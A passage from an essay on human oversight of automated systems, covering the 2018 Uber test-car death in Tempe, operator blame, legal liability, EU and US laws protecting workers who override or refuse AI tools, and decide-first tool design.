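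There is less evidence that the required training works. None of these sources measures whether it has prevented accidents, and the pilots in Casner's study who said they had practised instrument failures did no better when one happened. The researchers suspect that training covers a few familiar failures and doesn't prepare pilots for others. Similarly, an office that tests its checkers on the same three planted errors every year could leave them unprepared for other errors.

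RASG-PA credits new cockpit technology with reducing fatal accidents, even though pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for less than five minutes per flight on average. Aviation is therefore not a case against automation. Airlines kept the automation, and regulators added practice to make up for some of the hand flying pilots had lost.

The FAA also advises against quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. MedTech Corp's experience with query counts suggests one reason for caution, since a pilot short of hours could meet the quota by flying manually on the easiest stretches of a flight.

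Permission alone may not be enough, because airlines record flight data and some pilots fear punishment if they stray from the ideal path while flying by hand. RASG-PA advises airlines to dispel this fear and to tolerate more variation in the data while pilots practise. The caseworker's office would similarly have to leave practice letters out of her usage count and give her more time for them.

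## The Uber test driver and who is held responsible

Airlines make their pilots practise taking over from the automation. Uber's test drivers also had to take over when the automation failed, but they spent most of their time watching a car drive itself around the same few routes. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged only the test driver, Rafaela Vasquez.

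### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo running self-driving software that Uber was still developing. The fullest account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking into the car's path.

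| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Keeps changing the classification | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an imminent collision, but holds off braking for a second and gives no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
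| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber had built in the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Even after the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash completely, and otherwise Uber relied on the driver.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed that she hadn't. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said that she was looking at a work messaging app on a company phone while the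 show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The lower figure may be too cautious. The car was about 243 feet from the point of impact when it came out of a bend. With the braking force police measured there, it could have stopped from 44 mph in about 70 feet.

### What Uber had taken away

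Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. It then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two people.

Uber also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its braking switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research in the UK also found in a track test that the standard car either avoided a dummy pedestrian or slowed down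 a lot.

A camera in each car filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem. They still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked a recording of Vasquez. She had completed the route 73 times and received a reward for her performance in late 2017.

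The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision, possibly affected by drugs, to cross where she did. In *Death By Uber 4*, the human-factors consultant Marc Green objects that the investigators rightly describe how dozens of routine trips wear down a driver's vigilance, then inexplicably name the driver as the cause. A finding that one person's inattention caused a death is hard to read as anything but blame, although the NTSB states that its reports don't assign fault or blame.

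### One prosecution

Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk (2019) wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but she gave no reasons. Her decision removed the conflict, so the case went back to Maricopa County.

Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article. In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which in Arizona requires a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, which concerns the risk she created rather than the death. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) gave her three years of supervised probation.

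The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer argued that once Uber had put her in the car without a colleague, a crash was only a matter of time. He also said that the state, Uber, Vasquez and Herzberg all bore some responsibility, 12News reported.

### The moral crumple zone, step by step

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) discussed the Tempe crash before prosecutors had charged anyone. It starts from the fact that control over an automated system is spread among designers, managers, regulators and operators. This was true in Tempe, where engineers had delayed the braking, managers had removed the second person, and the state did no safety review of applications to test self-driving cars.

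Elish then argues that the operator has limited control when something goes wrong, because people are bad at suddenly taking over from a machine. The strongest example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall in the four minutes they had. Two of the three had mostly flown planes that pilots monitor more than they steer.

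The Tempe crash fits this step less well. Vasquez had a clear view and working brakes. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in her situation, but she needed to respond instantly only because she looked up so late.

Rules and public opinion still treat the operator as fully in charge. Under US rules, a pilot is directly responsible for operating the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying the autopilot does. Soon after the Tempe crash, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver.

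Elish concludes that the operator absorbs blame for things outside her control, and that this protects the technology's reputation. Vasquez did face the only criminal charge, but the technology's reputation suffered too. The NTSB described the software's failures in detail, and Arizona's governor ordered Uber's permission to test suspended. Uber stopped testing on public roads everywhere for nine months, then restarted on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Blaming Vasquez didn't spare Uber a prosecution either, since Polk had cleared the company 18 months before she was charged.

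Elish doesn't claim that every automated system has a moral crumple zone. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Its operators had no way to see the fault, and the public heard about the accidents only after months of investigation. Within days of Vasquez's crash, television stations were showing footage of her looking down. Elish writes about how people perceive blame, not about legal liability, so Vasquez's guilty plea doesn't refute the argument. The plea does show that an operator in a moral crumple zone can also have done something wrong.

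### A real fault in an impossible job

Nobody can stay alert for hours in front of a system that rarely fails, so it makes little sense to blame a driver because her mind wandered. But Vasquez chose to start a television show and could easily have chosen not to, so she can be at fault for that even if nobody could have done the job perfectly. The NTSB blurs this distinction by calling her behaviour both deliberate and "a typical effect of automation complacency". Both descriptions are partly true, since boring work tempts people to pick up their phones, as at least 18 of her colleagues had done.

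Some rough arithmetic helps separate her part from Uber's. If a fleet meets 100 hazards that only a human can deal with, and even a conscientious driver is inattentive 5% of the time (a guess), then with one such driver in each car, nobody is paying attention at 5 of the hazards on average. If the drivers look away 34% of the time, as Vasquez did, the number rises to 34. With two conscientious people in each car, whose lapses are independent, it falls to 0.25.

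On these figures, Vasquez made herself about seven times as likely to miss a hazard on her own shifts. By removing the second person, Uber made it 20 times as likely that some driver would miss one. That second figure is too high, because the second person mainly took notes and two bored colleagues can distract each other, although having a colleague in the car would also have made it awkward to watch a show. Uber could have predicted that one of its drivers would have a crash without knowing which one, and careful hiring would not have eliminated the risk.

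Luck also affected who was held responsible. Uber retrained and kept on nine other drivers who had broken the same rule as Vasquez but hadn't killed anyone.

### Taking the job and having it changed

Vasquez applied for a job supervising a self-driving car. She had at least three weeks of training and must have known that somebody could die if she didn't pay attention. The caseworker, by contrast, took a job deciding claims, and her office added the AI system later. It is fairer to hold people to a duty they chose than to one their employer added to a job they already had.

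But choosing a job doesn't help anyone stay attentive for longer. Vasquez's job also changed. When she joined in June 2017, test cars still carried two people, and she began training as the note-taker. In October, Uber switched her to training as a driver who would work alone. She could have quit then, as the caseworker could when the AI arrived, but she had signed up to be one of two people overseeing the car.

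### Lawsuits, prosecutions and licences

The law mostly ignores how an employee came to be responsible for a tool. It matters much more which kind of proceeding she faces. (What follows is the general position in the US, and details vary by state.)

In a negligence claim, the injured person has to show that someone owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and harmed them as a result. Professionals are compared with a competent member of the same profession. If an employee was negligent in the course of her work, her employer generally has to pay, even if its managers did nothing wrong. The employer may also be negligent itself, for example if it gives staff 15 seconds to check something that takes five minutes to check. The employee usually remains liable too, but claimants tend to pursue the employer because it has more money and better insurance.

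A criminal case needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, and usually depends on what a particular person did and knew. This is much easier to prove about a driver on video than about a company where one team delayed the braking, another cut the staff and a third rarely watched the recordings. That may be why prosecutors didn't charge Uber, although Polk's letter doesn't say so.

Professional discipline targets the licence holder. An employer's instructions may reduce the penalty but seldom excuse the conduct. The American Bar Association's model rules, for example, require junior lawyers to comply even when a supervisor tells them otherwise, unless the question is arguable and the supervisor's answer is reasonable. They also require supervisors to make reasonable efforts to see that their juniors comply.

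So for the same mistake, the employer may pay most of the money while the employee suffers the penalties that money can't cover. Uber settled with the family, and Vasquez got a criminal conviction. A nurse in Beebe's position may similarly worry more about her licence than about being sued, because the hospital's insurer would probably handle a lawsuit.

Discipline can also reach supervisors, as it did in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a prisoner's lawsuit in Alabama. A lawyer at the firm Butler Snow used ChatGPT to find citations and added them to two motions without checking them, and the cited cases did not exist. In July 2025 Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded three of the firm's lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. One was the head of the practice group, who had not used ChatGPT but whose name was on the filings.

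Manasco did not sanction the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI and had rules that this use broke. That seems fair, since the firm was trying to restrain its staff. But many firms now push staff to use AI, and such a firm could also have a written rule that lawyers must verify everything. If its workloads left no time to check, the rule would mainly help the firm blame the lawyer. *Johnson v. Dunn* doesn't settle how a court should treat such a firm, because nobody had required the lawyer to use ChatGPT.

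### How jurors treat a doctor who disagreed with the AI

Professionals deciding whether to override a tool may also think about how a jury would see their decision. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,334 US adults. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), participants judged two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and one who missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. Participants were randomly assigned to five versions of the lawsuits, one of which didn't mention AI.

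According to a summary of the results by AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, 72.9% of participants held the radiologist liable for missing the brain bleed when the AI had flagged it, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. For the lung cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. Bernstein said that missing something the AI had caught could be worse for radiologists than missing it without AI.

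Liability in the brain-bleed case fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the abnormalities the AI flagged were false alarms. This was lenient toward the radiologist, because a flagged scan still had an even chance of showing a bleed, which is a very good reason to look again. Participants may have taken "50%" to mean that the AI was just guessing.

Suppose a radiologist thinks a flag is wrong. If she follows it anyway, the patient gets another scan, and she is unlikely to be sued. If she overrides it and is right, probably nobody notices. If she overrides it and is wrong, there is a record that the AI found the problem, and jurors are nearly one and a half times as likely to hold her liable for the bleed as they would be if the AI had missed it. Her safest course is to follow some flags she doesn't believe. The hospital's penalty for wrongly overriding a sepsis alert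 has a similar effect, but here no employer has to impose the pressure.

This pressure isn't always bad. Like the blood test for sepsis, an extra scan is usually harmless, and some of the flags a radiologist doubts will be correct. The pressure is also mostly to act on the AI's flags, since a radiologist who sees a bleed that the AI missed has every reason to report it. The participants were judging invented cases, and most real malpractice claims never reach a jury, so the percentages are a poor guide to a radiologist's chances in court. But if radiologists believe that juries think this way, it will still affect their decisions.

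The employer's procedures also matter. *Medical malpractice and AI* (Radiology Business) describes a follow-up with nearly 300 mock jurors. They were more lenient toward a radiologist who read a scan both before and after seeing the AI's result than toward one who read it only after the AI had flagged it. It is not known whether reading the scan twice would also help the radiologist when the AI misses something (AJMC, 2026).

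### Why personal responsibility is worth keeping

There is a good case for holding operators responsible all the same. Vasquez could probably have prevented the crash by putting her phone away, and nobody else could have prevented it so easily that night. If test drivers knew that only the company would be held responsible for a crash, more of them might watch television on duty. Experiments on accountability have had mixed results, but none involved a penalty nearly as serious as a criminal conviction.

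However, people respond to a penalty only if they think it might happen to them. Uber's cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times, so on any one trip a driver could reasonably expect that nothing would go wrong. A small penalty that is likely can do more than a severe one that is very unlikely. If Uber had watched the recordings of a random 2% of trips, the chance of its checking at least one of Vasquez's 73 would have been

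1 − 0.98⁷³ ≈ 77%

Had she been using her phone on that trip, she might have been retrained or fired before she reached Herzberg.

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that alert both the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. Drivers are still responsible for watching the road, but they now have help doing it.

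## Laws on overriding a decision and on refusing a tool

A test driver is expected to brake when the car makes a mistake, but a nurse or insurance reviewer who overrides a tool may be marked down, lose pay or be fired. How freely they can override it therefore depends partly on what the law lets an employer punish. Two EU laws passed in 2024 require people to oversee certain automated systems, but only one bars employers from punishing those people for doing so.

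### What the two laws require

The AI Act splits responsibility for a high-risk system between its provider, usually the company that developed it, and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. *Article 14*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, sets out the provider's oversight duties. The provider must deliver the system so that the people assigned to oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stop it and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. They must also be able "to decide, in any particular situation, not to use" the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

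That last duty covers both refusing a tool and overriding it. It is a requirement for how the provider builds and supplies the product, not a right for workers, and it applies only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". A system with a working override button could satisfy it even if the employer disciplines everyone who presses the button.

The duty on automation bias is also modest, and the trial with AI-trained physicians suggested that awareness alone may not achieve much. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

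The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the employer's duties. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before it subjects them to a high-risk system, but it doesn't need their consent. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that companies often assume an organisational chart proves they have assigned oversight properly. A chart can show who has formal authority, but not whether anyone has ever used it.

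The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), covers companies such as Uber that organise work through an app. Under Article 10(2), their overseers must also have competence, training and authority, expressly including the authority to override automated decisions. The article protects them from dismissal, disciplinary measures and "other adverse treatment" for exercising their functions. This protection is easy to overlook. Ogletree, a US law firm, omits it from a list of ways in which the Directive goes further than the AI Act.

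"Other adverse treatment" seems broad enough to include a lower performance score or a lost bonus, so a platform that used either to enforce an agreement target would probably break the rule. Article 10(2) is meant to reduce *D*, the penalty for a wrong override in the formula for the sepsis alerts, to zero. Platforms must also provide enough staff for effective oversight, which would be hard to do if reviewers had 15 seconds a case.

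An employer could object that it must be able to discipline a reviewer who overrides carelessly. The Directive doesn't specify how careless an overseer can be before losing protection. Since overseers must be competent, the sensible reading is that a platform may still act against a reviewer for incompetence, but not for disagreeing with the system. In practice, the platform would have to show that the reviewer's decisions were wrong on the facts, which it could do with planted test cases but not with a count of overrides.

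### Whether the AI Act protects overseers indirectly

Articles 14 and 26 don't mention dismissal or discipline. A lawyer for a worker punished for an override would have to find protection elsewhere.

One could argue that someone who will lose her job for overriding a system lacks the "authority" or "necessary support" that Article 26 of the AI Act requires. This reading is reasonable, because Article 26 would otherwise achieve very little. But EU lawmakers adopted the Directive a few months after the AI Act and listed protection from dismissal separately from authority, which suggests that they didn't think authority included it. A court could accept or reject the argument.

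The provider's instructions for use may offer a better route. Article 14 lets a provider identify oversight measures for the deployer to put in place, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions. If those instructions prohibited employers from rewarding staff for agreeing with the system, an employer that set a target for how often staff agree with it would be breaking the Act. But few providers will want to tell the employers who buy their systems how to run performance reviews.

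Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. Those rules forbid retaliation, including dismissal, demotion and poor performance assessments. They would protect a nurse who reported that her hospital had assigned oversight to people without training, but not one who overrode an alert, because that isn't reporting a breach. This limit matters most in ordinary cases, where the tool is wrong about one patient and nobody has broken the law.

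The Act also leaves EU countries free to pass rules that are better for workers, so a national parliament could copy Article 10(2) into a law for hospitals or insurers.

### Who the Directive covers

A company counts as a digital labour platform only if it provides a service at a customer's request and at least partly at a distance by electronic means, organises individuals' paid work as an essential part of that service, and uses automated systems to monitor those individuals or make decisions about them. A hospital that uses software to plan its own nurses' shifts isn't a digital labour platform. Wray (2026) points out in *The Platform Work Directive*, a guide for European trade unions, that services for sharing assets, such as Airbnb, don't count either.

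Article 10(2) protects the people a platform puts in charge of overseeing the systems that manage couriers and drivers. It doesn't protect couriers and drivers for disagreeing with the app, but they can get an explanation of a decision, ask for a review and complain without retaliation, and a human must make any decision to suspend or close their account.

Even within a platform, it isn't obvious who counts as an overseer. The Directive gives three jobs to people:

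- overseeing and evaluating the effects of automated decisions, with a full evaluation at least every two years
- deciding whether to suspend or close a worker's account
- explaining decisions to workers as a designated contact person

Only the first of these roles comes with explicit protection from dismissal. Contact persons must have competence, training and authority, but Article 11 doesn't protect their jobs, and Article 10(5) requires only that a "human being" decide about accounts. A platform could therefore appoint a small oversight team with full protection and treat a much larger group of account reviewers as ordinary staff. A court might well decide that the reviewers oversee the system too, since Article 10(2) refers to overseeing individual decisions and overriding them, but the platform could argue that they don't.

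A reviewer who lost her job would also have to prove why. When platform workers show facts suggesting that a platform dismissed them for using their rights, the Directive generally makes the platform prove that it had another reason. That rule covers only people who perform platform work, so the reviewer would have to rely on national rules of evidence, and her employer could say that it dismissed her for being too slow.

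### A nurse, an insurance reviewer and an account reviewer

If a nurse in Beebe's position worked in an EU hospital, the hospital's sepsis prediction software would probably count as high-risk under the Act because it is a medical device. An AI system for triaging emergency patients is high-risk whether or not it is a medical device. The hospital would have to assign oversight to somebody with authority, but that could be the doctor rather than the nurse. A protocol that lets a nurse override an alert only with a physician's approval might therefore comply with the Act, although the nurse is the one at the bedside. Even if she found her shifts through an app, the Directive would give her rights only against the app's decisions about her work, not against the hospital's alert.

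The insurance reviewer's position depends on what her software is for. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes setting prices and assessing risk in life and health insurance, but it doesn't mention handling claims for private insurers. The list also includes deciding whether people qualify for public benefits and services, including healthcare, when a public authority or somebody acting for one uses the system. A European version of NaviHealth that managed publicly funded care could therefore fall under the Act, while one that handled only private claims might not. The caseworker's drafting tool would be high-risk if it evaluated who is entitled to money, but perhaps not if it only edited her wording.

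Both laws apply in the account reviewer's case, because AI that monitors workers' performance or helps decide whether to end their contracts is high-risk, and her employer is a platform. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. If those rates are roughly typical, a reviewer who approves every suspension will wrongly cut off many people's income.

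| Worker | High-risk under the AI Act? | AI Act duties apply from | Protected for overriding by the Directive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse with a sepsis alert | Probably | August 2028, or December 2027 for emergency triage | No |
| Insurance reviewer | Depends on the system's purpose and who pays for the care | December 2027, if at all | No |
| Platform's account reviewer | Yes | December 2027 | Probably, if she counts as an overseer |

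The dates in the table are later than companies had expected. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the AI Omnibus came into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those employers use to manage staff. They apply to AI built into products from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA. So at the end of 2026, no employer in the EU has to comply with Article 26 yet.

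### Four countries met the Directive's deadline

A directive binds governments, and in general nobody can enforce it against a private company until a national law puts it into effect. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had put the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of it into law, Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark.

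An account reviewer in Berlin who loses her job for reinstating too many drivers therefore can't yet rely on Article 10(2) against her employer. Governments that missed the deadline could be fined. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for being late with the whistleblower directive, which the AI Act relies on. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that unions worry some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws. The Platform Work Directive forbids governments to use it as a reason for reducing platform workers' protection.

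About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. Most employees don't, but their employers use similar software. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, cite an October survey in which 42% of small and medium-sized EU companies used AI or algorithmic management. The Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act that may extend some of the Directive's rules to ordinary workplaces. Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president, hoped the Commission would adopt the text, with a chapter on algorithmic management, in early December 2026. In *Psychosocial risks at work* (2026), the European Parliament's research service (EPRS) expected it by the end of the year. The Commission can only propose the law, so Parliament and the national governments would still have to agree to it, and the rules might take years to reach workplaces.

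Aloisi and De Stefano want the new act to include an enforceable right to independent human review, and a duty on employers to suspend harmful systems. That independence would be hard to guarantee without a rule like Article 10(2), because an employee can hardly review her employer's system independently if she is appraised partly on whether she agrees with it. Extending the article to conventional workplaces would not automatically help Beebe, because it covers only systems that manage workers. Lawmakers would also have to add systems that make predictions about patients, claimants and customers.

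### When a person's involvement counts under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law, is already in force across nearly all of these workplaces. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply to decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Even then, the person usually has the right to human intervention, to give their own view and to contest the decision. The exceptions are narrower for sensitive data such as health records.

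Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, employers can't avoid Article 22 just by having somebody click "approve". For a decision to fall outside the article, a person with the authority and competence to change it must carry out meaningful oversight. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard in 2023 to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications and knowledge the staff had.

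In another case, the German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. An insurer that set its staff a target of keeping within 1% of an algorithm's forecast would have trouble arguing that they didn't draw strongly on it. So an employer that penalises disagreement may turn what looks like a human decision into an automated one in law, and would then need one of the exceptions.

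Article 22 is a better defence against compelled agreement than it first appears, but the right belongs to the patient or the driver. A reviewer can't use it to challenge a bad appraisal, and patients and drivers seldom know that her employer has a target. A court also needs evidence from inside the workplace to determine whether reviewers were really free to disagree, as in the Lokken case, where the judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records on its coordinators.

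Unlike Article 22, the Directive has no exception that lets a platform leave a suspension to software. Automated dismissals can already be expensive under existing law. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems.

### Refusing the tool in Britain

None of these laws gives an employee a general right to do her job without AI. Article 14 comes closest, but it covers only particular situations and the people assigned to oversee a system. A caseworker who doesn't want to open the AI drafts has to rely on ordinary employment law, which by default requires employees to follow lawful and reasonable instructions.

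A British court considered a very similar refusal in 1984, in *Cresswell v Board of Inland Revenue*. Tax officers objected when the Revenue computerised work they had done with pen and paper, and it refused to pay them while they carried on by hand. The judge sided with the Revenue. He held that employees have to adapt to new methods, and that the officers would still be doing the same job in a different way. However, the employer must provide training and can't demand skills so difficult to acquire that it would be unreasonable to expect them.

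The caseworker would probably lose for the same reasons. She could argue that her case is different because the tax officers' computers did arithmetic and kept records, while her tool drafts the judgement she is employed to make. That argument would be stronger if she only signed what the tool produced, but as long as she may rewrite any draft, her employer can reasonably reply that her job is still the same. She would have better grounds for refusing an order to sign a letter she knows is wrong, because employees have a duty to obey only lawful and reasonable instructions. Ordinary employment law therefore gives somewhat more support to overriding a tool than to refusing it.

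The Equality Act 2010 might help a person with a deeper objection. It protects religious and philosophical beliefs, and a 2009 case about an employee's belief in the moral urgency of climate change, *Grainger v Nicholson*, set the usual test. The belief must

- be genuinely held
- be a belief, and not an opinion based on the present state of information
- concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour
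- be cogent, serious, cohesive and important
- be worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with human dignity and other people's rights.

The belief that only people should judge other people might pass the test. The view that a tool gets too many letters wrong would almost certainly fail the second condition, because it is an opinion that could change with the tool's next version. A worker whose belief passes could still lose the case, since an employer can usually justify a rule that applies to everyone if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

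The strongest legal claim belongs to employees who would object to the tool however accurate it was. This is awkward for oversight, because the most informative refusals would come from employees who have noticed that the tool is often wrong, and their legal claim is weaker.

An employee has more protection if the danger is immediate. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, an employer can't fairly dismiss her for taking appropriate steps to protect herself or others from danger she reasonably believes is serious and imminent. In 1999, a tribunal applied this to a chef who refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat, and held that "other persons" included the public. A British nurse who refused to give a dialysis patient a large dose of fluid, as Hart did in Nevada, would have a strong claim. The protection would cover refusing that dose for that patient, but not refusing to look at alerts.

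### Refusing the tool in the United States

Most American employees work at will, which means their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Refusing to use software isn't itself a forbidden reason, so a worker who refuses is protected only if the refusal also falls under one that is.

Private-sector employees who act together have the most legal scope to refuse a tool. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects "concerted activities" for mutual aid or protection, whether or not the employees have a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled for seven Baltimore machinists whose employer had fired them for walking out of a bitterly cold shop. Engineers who walked out together over a token leaderboard could make a similar claim, although the Act doesn't cover supervisors, independent contractors or government employees.

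But the Act generally doesn't protect employees who stay at work and refuse only the tasks they object to, because this is considered a partial strike. A group of programmers could therefore lawfully stop all work over a requirement to use AI, but could be fired for continuing to code without it. Protection also depends on the reason for the protest. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board ruled against nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because they had acted out of concern for the residents and not over their own working conditions. Nurses who object to false alerts are therefore more likely to be protected if they also object to the extra work the alerts create.

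A religious objection to workplace technology has succeeded at least once. Beverly Butcher, a coal miner in West Virginia, believed that using his employer's new hand scanner would associate him with the Mark of the Beast. The company refused him an exemption, although it let two workers with injured hands type in a number instead. Butcher retired, a jury found for him, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in 2017. The Supreme Court strengthened such claims in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), which requires an employer that refuses an accommodation to show that it would impose a substantial burden on its business. Excusing an engineer from tools that produce 90% of the company's code would be a much greater burden than excusing one miner from a scanner, and the engineer would also need a sincere religious belief.

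Federal safety rules allow an employee to refuse a task if a reasonable person would see a real danger of death or serious injury, there is no time to get an inspection, and the employee has, where possible, asked the employer to fix the problem and been refused. A test driver who learned that the company had switched off the car's emergency braking might qualify. These rules concern danger to employees themselves, so Hart couldn't have used them to protect his patient.

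### State laws on professional judgement

Some states do protect a nurse in Hart's position, under laws unrelated to AI. Texas forbids employers to punish a nurse for refusing an act that would breach her professional duties, if she gives this reason when she refuses. New York protects healthcare employees who refuse to take part in what they reasonably believe is improper patient care. The law defines improper care narrowly, as care that breaks a law or regulation and could seriously endanger the public or a particular patient. It might protect a nurse who refuses to give a risky dose of fluid, but almost certainly not one who refuses to do an unnecessary blood test.

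Newer state laws that mention AI mostly specify who makes a decision. Under California's SB 1120, in force since 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may decide that care isn't medically necessary, and an insurer's software may not base its conclusion solely on data about groups of patients. Arizona's HB 2175 requires an insurer's medical director to review a denial individually and use independent medical judgement. Both laws address what the AI Act calls authority, but neither regulates how an insurer appraises the people who exercise that authority.

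Two California bills would have gone further. AB 858, introduced in 2021, would have let staff who care for patients override health technology when their professional judgement required it, and would have barred employers from retaliating. It didn't become law. SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss staff. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

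| State measure | Status | Effect for a professional who disagrees with a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Texas law on nurses' refusals | In force | Protects a nurse who refuses an act that would breach her duties |
| New York law on healthcare employees | In force | Protects refusal of unlawful practices that endanger patients |
| California SB 1120 | In force | Reserves medical-necessity decisions for clinicians |
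| Arizona HB 2175 | Enacted in 2025 | Requires independent judgement before a denial |
| California AB 858 | Failed | Would have protected overrides directly |
| California SB 7 | Vetoed | Would have required human review of automated dismissals |

AB 858 resembles what National Nurses United now demands in its bill of rights and has partly won in contracts. It would have covered Beebe's blood test as well as Hart's fluids, because Beebe would have needed only a professional judgement about her patient and would not have had to show that the hospital's protocol was dangerous or illegal.

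## Tool designs meant to keep workers' judgement

A law like California's failed AB 858 would protect a nurse who overrides a tool, but it wouldn't help her notice when the tool is wrong. Whether she notices depends partly on what the tool shows her and when. The caseworker's tool shows her a finished letter before she has formed a view of the file, but its developers could have designed it differently.

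Design changes don't reliably help, though. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. The designs tested helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies, so the results may not apply well to people doing their own jobs.

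### Deciding before seeing the tool's answer

A decide-first tool shows its output only after the worker has recorded their own judgement. The caseworker would read the file, enter "eligible" or "not eligible" with her main reason, and then see the draft. The draft can't sway her first judgement because she hasn't seen it yet, and if the two differ, she knows where to look again.

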